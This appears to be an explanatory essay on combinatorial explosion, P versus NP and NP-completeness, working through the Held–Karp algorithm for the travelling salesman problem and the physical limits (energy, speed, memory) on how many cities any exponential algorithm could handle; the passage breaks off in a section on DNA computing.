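# Combinatorial explosion, P versus NP and the limits of artificial intelligence

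## What are P, NP and combinatorial explosion?

The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to its start. It is the best-known combinatorial search problem, one with a finite number of possible answers but far too many to try them all. Computational complexity theory studies how the work of solving such problems grows with their size. Its central open question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Much of what people want from artificial intelligence, such as planning, scheduling, circuit design and theorem proving, is combinatorial search, so the question bears on what AI systems could ever do.

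From a fixed starting city, there are n−1 choices for the next stop, n−2 for the one after, and so on. This gives (n−1)! possible orders, the product of all whole numbers up to n−1. Each tour has the same length in both directions, so the number of different tours is (n−1)!/2. Five cities allow 12 tours, ten allow 181,440, twenty allow about 6 × 10¹⁶, and sixty allow about 7 × 10⁷⁹. In his Turing Award lecture, *Combinatorics, Complexity, and Randomness*, Karp (1986) estimated that trying every 20-city tour at a million tours a second would take more than a thousand years. Adding a 21st city would multiply that time by 20.

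Computer scientists call this growth *combinatorial explosion*. Richard Karp first ran into it at IBM in 1959, in a group that wanted a program to design switching circuits. Despite its refinements, the program basically listed possible circuits in order of cost, and it never got beyond toy problems. He saw the same pattern in two decades of work on automatic theorem proving, where people were excited while the examples were small and then became disillusioned.

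A huge number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard, though. Karp's example is pairing n men with n women at the lowest total cost. There are n! possible pairings, more than there are tours, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in about n³ steps without examining most of them, so cases with thousands of people are manageable. The question is whether the TSP has a similar shortcut, and stating it precisely takes some definitions.

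### Running time

An *instance* is one concrete case of a problem. Garey and Johnson (1979), in *Computers and Intractability*, long the standard textbook on the subject, use a TSP instance with four cities and the six distances 10, 5, 9, 6, 9 and 3. Its three possible tours have lengths 27, 28 and 29. An algorithm solves the TSP only if it returns a shortest tour on every instance, not just most.

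The size of an instance, n, is for most purposes the number of cities. (Strictly, it is the length of the text that describes the instance to the computer, 32 symbols in the four-city case, because large distances take more symbols to write.) Running time is a function of n, the number of steps the algorithm takes on the hardest instance of that size (the *worst case*). An *average case* figure describes a typical instance instead, and is defined only for a specified probability distribution of instances.

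The exact number of steps depends on the machine and the programmer, so theorists ignore constant factors. They write that a running time f(n) is O(g(n)), read "big O of g", if there is a constant c such that f(n) never exceeds c times g(n). An algorithm that takes 3n² + 50n steps is O(n²), because 3n² + 50n never exceeds 53n².

*Polynomial time* means a running time bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. *Exponential time* means one that grows like cⁿ for some constant c above 1, so that each added unit of size multiplies the work. Trying all tours is worse still, since (n−1)!/2 in the end outgrows cⁿ for every c. The Held–Karp algorithm of 1962, which avoids much of the repetition, brings the TSP down to about n²·2ⁿ steps, but that is exponential too. Garey and Johnson worked out what the difference amounts to on a machine that performs a million steps a second:

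| Steps | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 40 | n = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n² | 0.0001 seconds | 0.0004 seconds | 0.0016 seconds | 0.0036 seconds |
| n⁵ | 0.1 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 1.7 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 2ⁿ | 0.001 seconds | 1 second | 12.7 days | 366 centuries |
| 3ⁿ | 0.059 seconds | 58 minutes | 3,855 centuries | 1.3 × 10¹³ centuries |

Faster hardware helps only to a limited extent. On a machine a thousand times faster, the largest instance that an n⁵ algorithm can finish in an hour nearly quadruples in size, while for a 2ⁿ algorithm it grows by only about ten units.

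### Why polynomial time counts as feasible

The practice of equating "efficient" with "polynomial time" goes back to a 1964 talk by Alan Cobham and a 1965 paper by Jack Edmonds. Johnson (2012), in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, credits them with first seeing that the class of problems solvable in polynomial time deserved study. Edmonds's paper, *Paths, Trees, and Flowers*, gives an algorithm for finding the largest possible set of non-overlapping pairs of linked points in a network. The obvious method takes exponential time, while his takes at most about n⁴ steps for a network of n points. He wanted a way to say that this was an achievement and not a programming detail, so he called such algorithms "good". He thought that the difference between polynomial and exponential growth often matters more in practice than the difference between finite and infinite.

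Another reason for the convention is that polynomial time hardly depends on the choice of computer. A Turing machine, the minimal model of a computer that Alan Turing devised in the 1930s, reads and writes one square of a tape at a time, but it can reproduce T steps of a machine with ordinary random-access memory in roughly T³ steps. The two machines can therefore solve the same problems in polynomial time. Polynomial procedures also combine well, since a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial. Garey and Johnson also observed that the polynomial algorithms people find for natural problems tend to have exponents of 2 or 3 and to rest on some insight into the problem, whereas most exponential ones are variations on exhaustive search.

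The convention that polynomial algorithms are feasible and exponential ones are not isn't true by definition, and it is easy to construct exceptions. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but already needs about 10³⁰ steps at n = 2, while one that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps is exponential but needs only about 22,000 at n = 100,000. The exponential algorithm takes fewer steps until n reaches about 16.6 million, at which point both need about 10⁷²² steps, far more than any computer could finish.

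There are also less contrived exceptions, such as the simplex method, which is widely used in industrial planning. It takes exponential time on certain artificial inputs but is quick on nearly all the inputs practitioners give it. In 1965 Edmonds still considered it an open question how "good" the simplex method was in his sense, and he warned that a rigid criterion could hold back the development of useful algorithms. Garey and Johnson thought such exceptions were rare.

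### Solving and checking

The definitions of P and NP cover only yes-or-no questions, so the TSP is restated to ask whether, given the distances and a number k, there is a tour no longer than k. For the four-city instance, the answer is "yes" at k = 27 and "no" at k = 26. This version is not much easier than finding the shortest tour. Anyone with a fast method for answering it could find the shortest length by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. To find the tour itself, they could make one road at a time extremely long and ask whether there is still a tour of the shortest length. If the answer is "yes", the road isn't needed and stays long; if it is "no", they restore the road's original length. Once every road has been tested, the roads that still have their original lengths form a shortest tour.

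*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short *certificate*, which is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the TSP, the certificate is a tour of length k or less. The checker confirms that the tour visits each city once, adds up the n distances and compares the total with k. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", after an imaginary machine that can guess a certificate and then check it. It does not stand for "not polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem in polynomial time does not need a certificate.

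The definition of NP requires short certificates only for "yes" answers. A tour of length 27 proves that the answer at k = 27 is "yes", but it does not prove that the answer at k = 26 is "no", so it does not show that the tour is the shortest. Nobody knows of a short certificate for "no" answers that would work on all TSP instances.

Another problem in NP, and the one from which much of the theory starts, is *3-SAT*. Its instances are lists of conditions, or clauses, each an "or" of at most three variables or their negations, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. For example:

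- x or y or z
- not x, or not y, or z
- not x, or y, or not z

Three variables allow eight assignments, and each of these clauses excludes exactly one, so five remain. Making x false and y true satisfies every clause, whatever the value of z. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments. The certificate is an assignment that satisfies every clause.

### Reductions

A *reduction* is a fast translation of one problem into another, so that solving the second solves the first. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is a convenient example. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with links (edges) between some pairs of them, and the task is to decide whether it has a cycle that passes through every vertex once (Wayne, 2005). The edges have no distances attached.

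Suppose a graph has five vertices A, B, C, D and E, and the edges AB, BC, CD, DE, EA and AC. In the TSP version, the vertices are cities. Each pair joined by an edge is a distance of 1 apart, and each of the four other pairs is 2 apart. The question is whether there is a tour of length 5 or less. Any tour of five cities has five legs, each at least 1 long, so it can have length 5 only if every leg follows an edge of the graph. Such a tour is a Hamiltonian cycle, and here A–B–C–D–E–A is one.

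If we remove the edge DE, vertex E has only one edge left, so no cycle can pass through it. In the translated instance, the distance from D to E becomes 2 and the shortest tour has length 6, so the answer at k = 5 correctly changes to "no".

The same method works for n vertices, with k = n, and requires writing down only n(n−1)/2 distances. A polynomial-time algorithm for the TSP would therefore give one for Hamiltonian cycle. This means that the TSP is at least as hard as Hamiltonian cycle, apart from the polynomial time needed for the translation, not that the TSP is easy.

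A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is both NP-hard and in NP. The yes-or-no version of the TSP is NP-complete. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard but not NP-complete, because it is not a yes-or-no question.

### Cook, Levin and Karp

It is not obvious that any NP-complete problem exists, because all of the infinitely many problems in NP must reduce to it. *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (Cook, 1971) showed that satisfiability is NP-complete by describing computation in logic. Any problem in NP has a guess-and-check procedure that ends within a polynomial number of steps. For each step of a run of that procedure, Cook introduced true-or-false variables to record which symbol is on each square of the tape, which square the machine is reading, and which internal state it is in. He then added clauses that require the run to start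 from the given input, follow the machine's rules at each step, and end in acceptance. Some assignment satisfies all the clauses exactly when some certificate passes the check. The formula's length is polynomial in the length of the input, so a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

Cook also showed that three items per clause are enough, and this version of the problem is called 3-SAT. He could not fit two problems into his scheme: recognising prime numbers, and deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved in 2002 that recognising primes is in P.

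Leonid Levin, a student in Moscow, independently reached much the same results, working in a Soviet tradition of research on *perebor* (Russian for brute-force search). His two-page paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973), omits nearly all the proofs. It lists six "universal" problems to which every search problem with checkable answers reduces. Levin remarked in passing that nobody had yet shown even that finding a mathematical proof takes longer than verifying one.

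Karp's contribution was to show how far the phenomenon reached. His 1972 paper presented 21 NP-complete problems of packing, covering, routing, scheduling and the like, many of which practitioners had struggled with for years. He did not find every reduction himself: Karp (2010), introducing a reprint of *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, recalls that the one for Hamiltonian cycles in ordinary undirected graphs defeated him, and that Eugene Lawler and Robert Tarjan each supplied it. Joined to the translation with distances 1 and 2, it completes a chain from any problem in NP, through satisfiability, to the TSP. Hundreds more problems followed within a few years. They stand or fall together, since a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for all. (The name came later. According to Johnson, Donald Knuth polled the field in 1973 on "Herculean", "formidable" and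 "arduous", and the write-in candidate "NP-complete" won.)

These papers did not prove that any of the problems is hard. Karp wrote in his opening lines that his theorems "strongly suggest, but do not imply" that the problems are intractable, as quoted in *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on the *Computational Complexity* blog. Whether they are intractable depends on whether every problem in NP is also in P. This is the P versus NP question, and nobody has settled it. If P = NP, all NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, and if P ≠ NP, none of them does. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that they need exponential time, because some running times, such as n raised to the power log n, fall between polynomial and exponential.

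### What NP-hardness does not cover

If P ≠ NP, the NP-hardness of the travelling salesman problem (TSP) means that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the shortest route for every set of cities. It doesn't mean that computers cannot find good routes through many cities, although people often read it that way.

The NP-hardness of the TSP concerns only exact answers, and as Karp points out, a real salesman would probably settle for a tour a few percent longer than the best one. For some NP-hard problems, fast algorithms find good approximate answers. For example, to pack items into as few bins as possible, one can take them from largest to smallest and put each into the first bin with room. David Johnson proved that this never needs more than about 22 percent more bins than the optimum. For certain other problems, however, a fast algorithm with any guaranteed bound on its error would imply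 P = NP.

NP-hardness is also a claim about all instances of a problem at once. Karp describes worst-case analysis as imagining an infinitely intelligent adversary who studies the algorithm and then picks the input on which it performs worst. The instances that arise in nature and commerce are rarely that bad. For example, if all the cities lie along one straight road, the shortest tour is to drive to one end, then to the other, and back to the start, which is easy to work out however many cities there are. Some instances of each size may be extremely hard, but NP-hardness gives no information about how common they are or whether anybody will ever need to solve one.

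Finally, NP-hardness concerns growth as n increases without limit. If we cap the number of cities and the number of digits in the distances, only finitely many instances remain. In principle, a table could hold all their answers, and an algorithm that looked them up would always finish within some fixed time. The table would be far too large to build, but because it exists mathematically, no theorem about NP-hardness can, by itself, set a lower limit on the time needed to solve one particular list of sixty cities, or sixty thousand.

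## How many cities can an exponential-time algorithm handle within the limits of physics?

It is easy to work out how many steps a given algorithm takes on sixty cities, although no theorem sets a minimum time for one particular list of sixty cities. Comparing such counts with the energy, time and memory that physics allows gives the largest instance the algorithm could ever finish. Held–Karp is the natural algorithm to examine because it finds a shortest tour on every instance, and nobody has since found a method with a much better worst-case running time. Richard Bellman published it in 1962, and Michael Held and Richard Karp published it independently in the same year.

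### The Held–Karp algorithm

A shortest tour from city A must visit its first few stops in the order that gives the shortest path from A to the last of them, because otherwise a better order would shorten the whole tour. The rest of the tour depends only on which cities the traveller has already visited and where he is now. An algorithm therefore needs to store only the length of the shortest path for each set of visited cities and each possible last city.

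Write T(S, c) for the length of the shortest path that starts at A, visits every city in the set S once and ends at c, which is one of the cities in S. Let d(b, c) be the distance from b to c. If c is the only city in S, then T(S, c) = d(A, c). Otherwise the path reached c from some other city b in S, so

T(S, c) = the minimum, over all b in S other than c, of T(S without c, b) + d(b, c).

The algorithm works through the sets in order of size, so the values on the right are already in the table. Once it has covered all the cities, it adds the distance back to A for each possible last city and takes the smallest total.

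Here is an instance with five cities:

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| B | | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| C | | | 2 | 6 |
| D | | | | 5 |

Held–Karp produces this table from it:

| Cities visited after A | Ending at B | Ending at C | Ending at D | Ending at E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | | | |
| C | | 7 | | |
| D | | | 6 | |
| E | | | | 4 |
| B, C | 11 | 7 | | |
| B, D | 14 | | 11 | |
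| B, E | 9 | | | 8 |
| C, D | | 8 | 9 | |
| C, E | | 10 | | 13 |
| D, E | | | 9 | 11 |
| B, C, D | 12 | 13 | 9 | |
| B, C, E | 14 | 13 | | 13 |
| B, D, E | 16 | | 13 | 16 |
| C, D, E | | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| B, C, D, E | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 |

The entry for B, C and D ending at D compares two paths. One reaches D from B, for a total of 11 + 8 = 19, and the other reaches it from C, for a total of 7 + 2 = 9. The algorithm keeps the 9 and discards every tour that begins A–C–B–D. With five cities this eliminates one tour, and with fifty it eliminates one for every possible order of the remaining 46.

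Adding the return leg to the last row gives 15 + 3 = 18, 15 + 7 = 22, 15 + 6 = 21 and 14 + 4 = 18. The shortest tour therefore has length 18. Tracing back which choice produced each minimum gives A–B–C–D–E–A. (The other 18 is the same tour in reverse.)

The table has (n−1)·2ⁿ⁻² entries, or 32 here. Filling it takes (n−1)(n−2)·2ⁿ⁻³ additions after the first four rows, or 48 here, which is no improvement on adding up 12 tours. With ten cities, however, the table takes 9,216 additions, compared with 181,440 tours to add up. Computer scientists usually round the figures up to n·2ⁿ entries and n²·2ⁿ steps, as Dallant and Kozma (2026) do in *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems*. Using the rounded figures lowers the city counts given below by two or three.

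| Cities | Tours to try | Held–Karp steps | Held–Karp table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4.2 × 10⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁷ |
| 50 | 3.0 × 10⁶² | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 100 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵⁵ | 1.3 × 10³⁴ | 1.3 × 10³² |
| 300 | 5.1 × 10⁶¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁹⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁹² |

The machine in Karp's example tries a million tours a second and needs more than a thousand years for 20 cities. At a million steps a second, Held–Karp would take about seven minutes, but each extra city still slightly more than doubles the work. Hardware 1,000 times faster provides about ten doublings, so Held–Karp could handle only nine more cities in the same time, going from 50 to 59 or from 100 to 109, while trying every tour would gain one city in either case.

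Memory runs out sooner than time. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second could do the arithmetic for 50 cities in about three seconds, but at eight bytes an entry the table would fill 450,000 one-terabyte disks. The practical limit was far lower in 1962, when R. H. Gonzales used dynamic programming (the general method of building up answers from a table like this one) to solve problems with up to 10 cities on an IBM 1620, according to a report listed in a University of Waterloo bibliography.

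*TSP Escapes the O(2ⁿn²) Curse* (2024) slightly reduces the n²·2ⁿ running time by treating the recurrence as a kind of matrix multiplication. But no known algorithm for the general problem runs in about cⁿ steps with c below 2.

### Trading memory for time

An algorithm can avoid the huge table by recomputing entries whenever it needs them. The standard way to do this comes from Gurevich and Shelah's *Expected Computation Time for Hamiltonian Path Problem* (1987), which describes it for Hamiltonian cycles. Björklund and Husfeldt later pointed out that it extends easily to the TSP.

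The method tries every way to choose which half of the cities comes first in the tour, and at which cities the two halves begin and end. It solves each half in the same way. There are at most 2ⁿ ways to choose half of n cities, at most 2 to the power n/2 ways to divide each half again, and so on. Multiplying these gives 2 to the power n + n/2 + n/4 + …, which is less than 2²ⁿ = 4ⁿ. The choice of end cities adds a further factor that grows much more slowly. At any moment the program stores only its current choice at each of about log₂ n levels, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough. But the method is slower, taking about 10³⁰ steps for 50 cities instead of 3 × 10¹⁸.

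One compromise between the two methods splits the tour once and then runs Held–Karp on the halves, which takes about 2.83ⁿ steps and 1.41ⁿ units of memory. The product of the two bases is 4, as it is for Held–Karp (2 × 2) and Gurevich–Shelah (4 × 1). Koivisto and Parviainen reduced the product to about 3.93 in 2010, and Dallant and Kozma have now reduced it to below 3.572, with about 2.53ⁿ steps and 1.41ⁿ units of memory.

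In the simplest version of their method, the program picks half of the cities at random and assumes that about the first 44 percent of the tour lies entirely inside that half and the last 44 percent entirely outside it. Under this assumption, far fewer sets of cities can occur as the beginning of the tour, so the table is much smaller. Most picks fail, but the program makes enough of them that one very probably succeeds. It is still unknown whether any method restricted to polynomial memory can beat 4ⁿ, according to the survey *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026).

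### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM found that erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy. Erasure turns two possible logical states, 0 and 1, into one. But the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of a closed system never evolve into the same state. The distinction between 0 and 1 must therefore pass into the surroundings, normally as heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

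Held–Karp, as people normally program it, constantly erases information, because each time it takes a minimum it discards the other candidates. If each step erases only one bit, the available energy limits the number of steps. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules in a year. At Landauer's minimum, that is enough energy for 4.2 × 10⁵⁴ steps, which would handle 45 cities by trying every tour and 166 by Held–Karp. Cooling the computer to 3 K would allow a hundred times as many steps and add seven cities to the Held–Karp figure. The table for 166 cities would have about 1.6 × 10⁵² entries. At one bit per atom, a computer that could store it would have roughly the mass of Jupiter.

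A data centre that draws one gigawatt, about as much as the largest AI data centres of 2026, uses 3.2 × 10¹⁶ joules a year. At Landauer's minimum, that is enough for 1.1 × 10³⁷ steps, or 109 cities by Held–Karp. Real chips are much less efficient. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per logical operation, which reduces the total to 3.2 × 10³² steps and 94 cities. Making chips 35,000 times more efficient, the most Landauer's principle allows, would therefore add only 15 cities.

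These figures are overestimates, because each step of Held–Karp requires an addition and a comparison of whole numbers, which together take several hundred logical operations. A realistic count would be nine or ten cities lower.

Landauer's minimum applies to erasure, though, and Charles Bennett, also of IBM, worked out in 1973 that a computer doesn't have to erase anything. His *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* explains that a programmer can rewrite any deterministic computation as reversible steps, provided it keeps a copy of its input. The rewritten program computes its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to clear its working memory. By his account, the reversible version need not take much more time or memory than the original.

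Some critics have argued that reversible steps must also dissipate at least kT ln 2, since every real device does. Bennett replies that there are explicit designs that avoid this loss. In one, by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, colliding balls carry out the logic without friction. In others, random thermal motion drives the computation, and the energy lost per step falls towards zero as the machine runs more slowly. Other critics have claimed that even irreversible steps need not dissipate energy. Bennett answers that their schemes contain a hidden erasure where two branches of a program merge, because the machine's state no longer records which branch it came from.

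For long computations, the most important objection concerns errors. Real machines make mistakes, and correcting them requires erasing the random bits that record what went wrong. Reilly and Lloyd show that the number of fresh bits required grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the error rate. So reversible computing reduces the energy needed, but not to zero. For example, if one operation in 10¹⁵ went wrong, correction would require erasing about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits per step. A year of sunlight would then be enough for about 210 cities instead of 166.

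### Limits on speed and memory

Energy also limits how fast a computer can run, even if it dissipates none. Hans Bremermann proposed such a limit in 1962, usually quoted as mc²/h, where m is the computer's mass, c the speed of light and h Planck's constant. For one kilogram, the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Other physicists objected that his argument misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

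Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin put the idea on a firmer footing in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998). They asked how long a quantum system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy must take to reach a state that a measurement can always tell apart from its starting state. The proof is short, and *Spacetime foam* (2008) reproduces it. A quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies Eᵢ, with weights pᵢ that add up to 1. After a time t, the overlap between the current state and the original one has real part Σ pᵢ cos(Eᵢt/ħ) and imaginary part −Σ pᵢ sin(Eᵢt/ħ), where ħ = h/2π. For every x of at least 0,

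cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Putting x = Eᵢt/ħ and adding up with the weights pᵢ gives

real part ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ) + (2/π) × imaginary part.

When the two states are fully distinguishable, both parts are zero, so t is at least πħ/2E, which equals h/4E. If every logical operation takes the computer to a fully distinguishable state, the computer can perform at most 4E/h operations a second.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. He counted all of its mass as usable energy, which is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc². The laptop could then perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more processors would not change the total, because each would run proportionally more slowly. In a year the laptop would perform 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ operations,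 enough for Held–Karp on 178 cities.

The laptop could not store the table, however. Lloyd estimated its memory at 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, based on its maximum entropy, a measure of how many different states the matter and radiation in a litre could be in. Even at one bit per entry, that is enough for only 97 cities. The laptop would run out of memory in about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds.

Jacob Bekenstein derived a more general limit on memory. A system of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, or about 10⁴² bits for a kilogram in a litre. Black holes reach this bound exactly, but because the bound shrinks with the radius, squeezing the laptop into a black hole would reduce its memory to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits by Lloyd's calculation, enough for a table of 49 cities.

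Lloyd didn't suggest that anyone could build the ultimate laptop. At full capacity, its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, with a temperature of about 600 million K. Even if only one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. He also worked out a less extreme version that stores one bit per atom and leaves the atoms intact. It would hold about 10²⁵ bits, enough for a Held–Karp table for 76 cities, and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

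### The observable universe

Lloyd's later paper *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) estimates how much computation all the matter within our cosmic horizon could have performed since the Big Bang. Lloyd multiplied the density of matter by the volume within the horizon to get the available energy, then applied the Margolus–Levitin limit over the age of the universe. The result is about 10¹²⁰ operations, which, apart from constant factors, is the square of the universe's age in Planck times (5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds each). For memory, he imagined converting all the matter into radiation, the state with the most entropy, and got about 10⁹⁰ bits.

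With 10¹²⁰ operations and one operation per tour, trying every tour is possible for up to 81 cities, which have 80!/2 = 3.6 × 10¹¹⁸ tours. 82 cities have 2.9 × 10¹²⁰. If we also count the additions needed to find the length of each tour, the limit drops to 80. Held–Karp can handle 381 cities, since 381² × 2³⁸¹ is about 7 × 10¹¹⁹ and one more city would take the total above 10¹²⁰.

The table below gives the corresponding figures for all the budgets. They assume that each step is one operation and that Held–Karp has unlimited memory, and they ignore the smaller factors in the Gurevich–Shelah running time.

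| Budget | Steps | Cities, trying every tour | Cities, Gurevich–Shelah | Cities, Held–Karp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gigawatt for a year, with present transistors | 3.2 × 10³² | 31 | 53 | 94 |
| One gigawatt for a year, at Landauer's minimum (300 K) | 1.1 × 10³⁷ | 34 | 61 | 109 |
| The Sun's output for a year, at Landauer's minimum (300 K) | 4.2 × 10⁵⁴ | 45 | 90 | 166 |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer for a year | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | 47 | 96 | 178 |
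| The observable universe since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | 81 | 199 | 381 |

The universe's budget is about 3 × 10⁸⁷ times that of the data centre with present transistors, and it buys Held–Karp 287 more cities.

With only 10⁹⁰ bits of memory, Held–Karp can't reach 381 cities. Its full table fits for up to 290 cities at one bit per entry, or 284 at a more realistic 64 bits. Dallant and Kozma's trade-off, which takes about 2.2ⁿ steps and 1.8ⁿ units of memory, would stay within the limits on both steps and memory up to nearly 350 cities. This again ignores smaller factors, which would lower the number somewhat.

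Lloyd's estimates are rough, but errors in them hardly change the number of cities. He took the universe to be 10 billion years old and dropped most constant factors. Putting the modern figure of 13.8 billion years into his formula gives 6.5 × 10¹²¹ operations, which raises the number of cities Held–Karp could handle from 381 to 387. A bigger uncertainty is whether gravity could store information. If it could, Lloyd's memory estimate would rise to 10¹²⁰ bits, and the number of steps would again be the tighter limit. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* gives about 10¹²² bits for the horizon that an accelerating universe approaches, which would be enough to hold the table for 396 cities. Waiting would not help much either. Krauss and Starkman calculated in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) that the computation still possible in an accelerating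 universe is finite and comparable to Lloyd's figure for the past.

A more serious problem with the step counts for the ultimate laptop and the universe is that both assume each logical operation takes the computer to a fully distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that this isn't necessary. He described a quantum computer with a built-in clock that tracks how far the computation has got. The clock starts out spread over a wide range of readings at once, and the whole spread then moves along. This lets the machine perform any number of operations while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states, and the ratio of its speed to its energy has no upper limit.

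Jordan doesn't think the universe allows unlimited computing speed. In his basic design, the clock needs an extra quantum bit for every operation, so the number of operations could not exceed the available memory. A more compact clock is possible, but it requires more complicated interactions between the bits. It is also unclear whether such a machine could cope with noise. He expects that limits on how densely bits can be packed and how fast signals can travel would restore a maximum speed. The figure of 10¹²⁰ is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it requires an assumption beyond the Margolus–Levitin theorem. The estimate of 10⁹⁰ bits does not use that assumption, so the limit of about 290 cities for the full Held–Karp table still holds.

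These limits apply to particular algorithms. Held–Karp fills in the same number of entries whatever the distances are, so it would run out of memory on 300 cities along a straight road, even though the shortest tour there is obvious. To establish a limit on the problem itself, someone would have to prove that every algorithm needs a comparable number of steps, and nobody has. Other exact methods have solved some much larger instances. In *On the solution of traveling salesman problems*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues describe a method based on linear programming that found a shortest tour of 13,509 cities. Held–Karp would have needed more than 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ steps for the same cities.

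## Do parallel or quantum computers remove the limit?

Splitting a computation among k processors cuts the elapsed time by a factor of at most k, because they can take at most k steps at once. It doesn't reduce the total *work*, which is the number of steps all the processors take together. Landauer's minimum applies to the total work, so splitting the computation doesn't save any of that energy.

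Suppose one processor has just enough time to check all 2ⁿ assignments of a 3-SAT instance. With k processors, n can grow by at most log₂ k, just as it would with a single processor k times as fast. A million processors therefore add 19 variables, and 10²⁴ processors, about the number of atoms in 20 grams of carbon, add 79. The gain for Held–Karp is slightly smaller. If one processor can handle 50 cities, a million can handle 69 and 10²⁴ can handle 127.

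Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, makes the same point in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005). If 10²⁰ processors can do something in time T, one processor can do it in time 10²⁰T. That factor matters for some applications, but he calls it "peanuts" for 3-SAT instances with hundreds of thousands of variables.

### Dividing the work

Even a speedup of k from k processors requires work that divides evenly among them. Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the sequential part of a program soon dominates its running time as processors are added. If a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence, k processors give a speedup of at most 1/(s + (1−s)/k), which never exceeds 1/s. If 1 percent of the work is sequential, a thousand processors give a speedup of at most about 91, and no number of processors gives more than 100.

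Richard Brent's 1974 bound is more detailed. Let W be the total number of steps and D the length of the longest chain in which each step needs the result of the one before. The elapsed time on k processors is at least W/k and at least D, and Brent showed that W/k + D is always enough if communication takes no time.

By this measure, Held–Karp is very well suited to parallel computers. Table entries for sets of the same size don't depend on one another, so enough processors could fill them all in at once. For 60 cities, the algorithm takes about 4 × 10²¹ steps in total, but the longest chain of steps that must run in order is only a few hundred. Finishing that quickly, however, would require a number of processors that grows exponentially with the number of cities.

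### The speed of light

The space that processors occupy also limits how many can work on a problem in a given time. To contribute to an answer within time t, a processor must receive the instance and send back its result, so it can be at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. The volume within that distance is πc³t³/6. If each processor takes up at least some fixed volume, the number that can help grows at most like t³. Each can perform a number of steps proportional to t, so the total work grows at most like t⁴, which is polynomial. Performing 2ⁿ steps therefore still takes time at least proportional to 2 to the power n/4.

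For example, if all the space within half a light-year were filled with one-cubic-millimetre processors, each performing a billion steps a second, they could perform at most 1.4 × 10⁷³ steps in a year. That is enough for Held–Karp on 227 cities. In two years, a ball of twice the radius could do sixteen times as much work, enough for four more cities.

Gravity lowers the limit further. A ball of silicon that size would have far more than enough mass to collapse into a black hole. The mass that a sphere can hold without collapsing is proportional to its radius, not its volume, so the number of processors of a given mass can grow only in proportion to t, and the total work in proportion to t². If the processors in the example are as dense as silicon, this reduces the limit for one year from 227 cities to 199.

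### DNA computing

Molecules are so small that computing with vast numbers of them in parallel looks promising. Leonard Adleman (1994) used DNA to solve a Hamiltonian path problem on a graph with seven vertices and one-way edges. The question was whether a path led from a given first vertex to a given last one and passed through every vertex exactly once.

DNA strands are sequences of the four bases A, C, G and T, and two strands stick together where their bases are complementary (A with T, C with G). Adleman gave each vertex a random 20-base name. For each edge, he made a strand consisting of the second half of the start vertex's name followed by the first half of the end vertex's name. He also made strands complementary to the vertex names. Each of these could stick to an edge strand entering its vertex and another leaving it, holding the two end to end while an enzyme joined them.

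His popular account, *Computing with DNA*, illustrates the code with four cities, each with a name only eight bases long. The solution is the strand GCAGTCGGACTGGGCTATGTCCGA. Its first four bases are the second half of the first city's name, the next sixteen are the full names of the second and third cities, and the last four are the first half of the fourth city's name.

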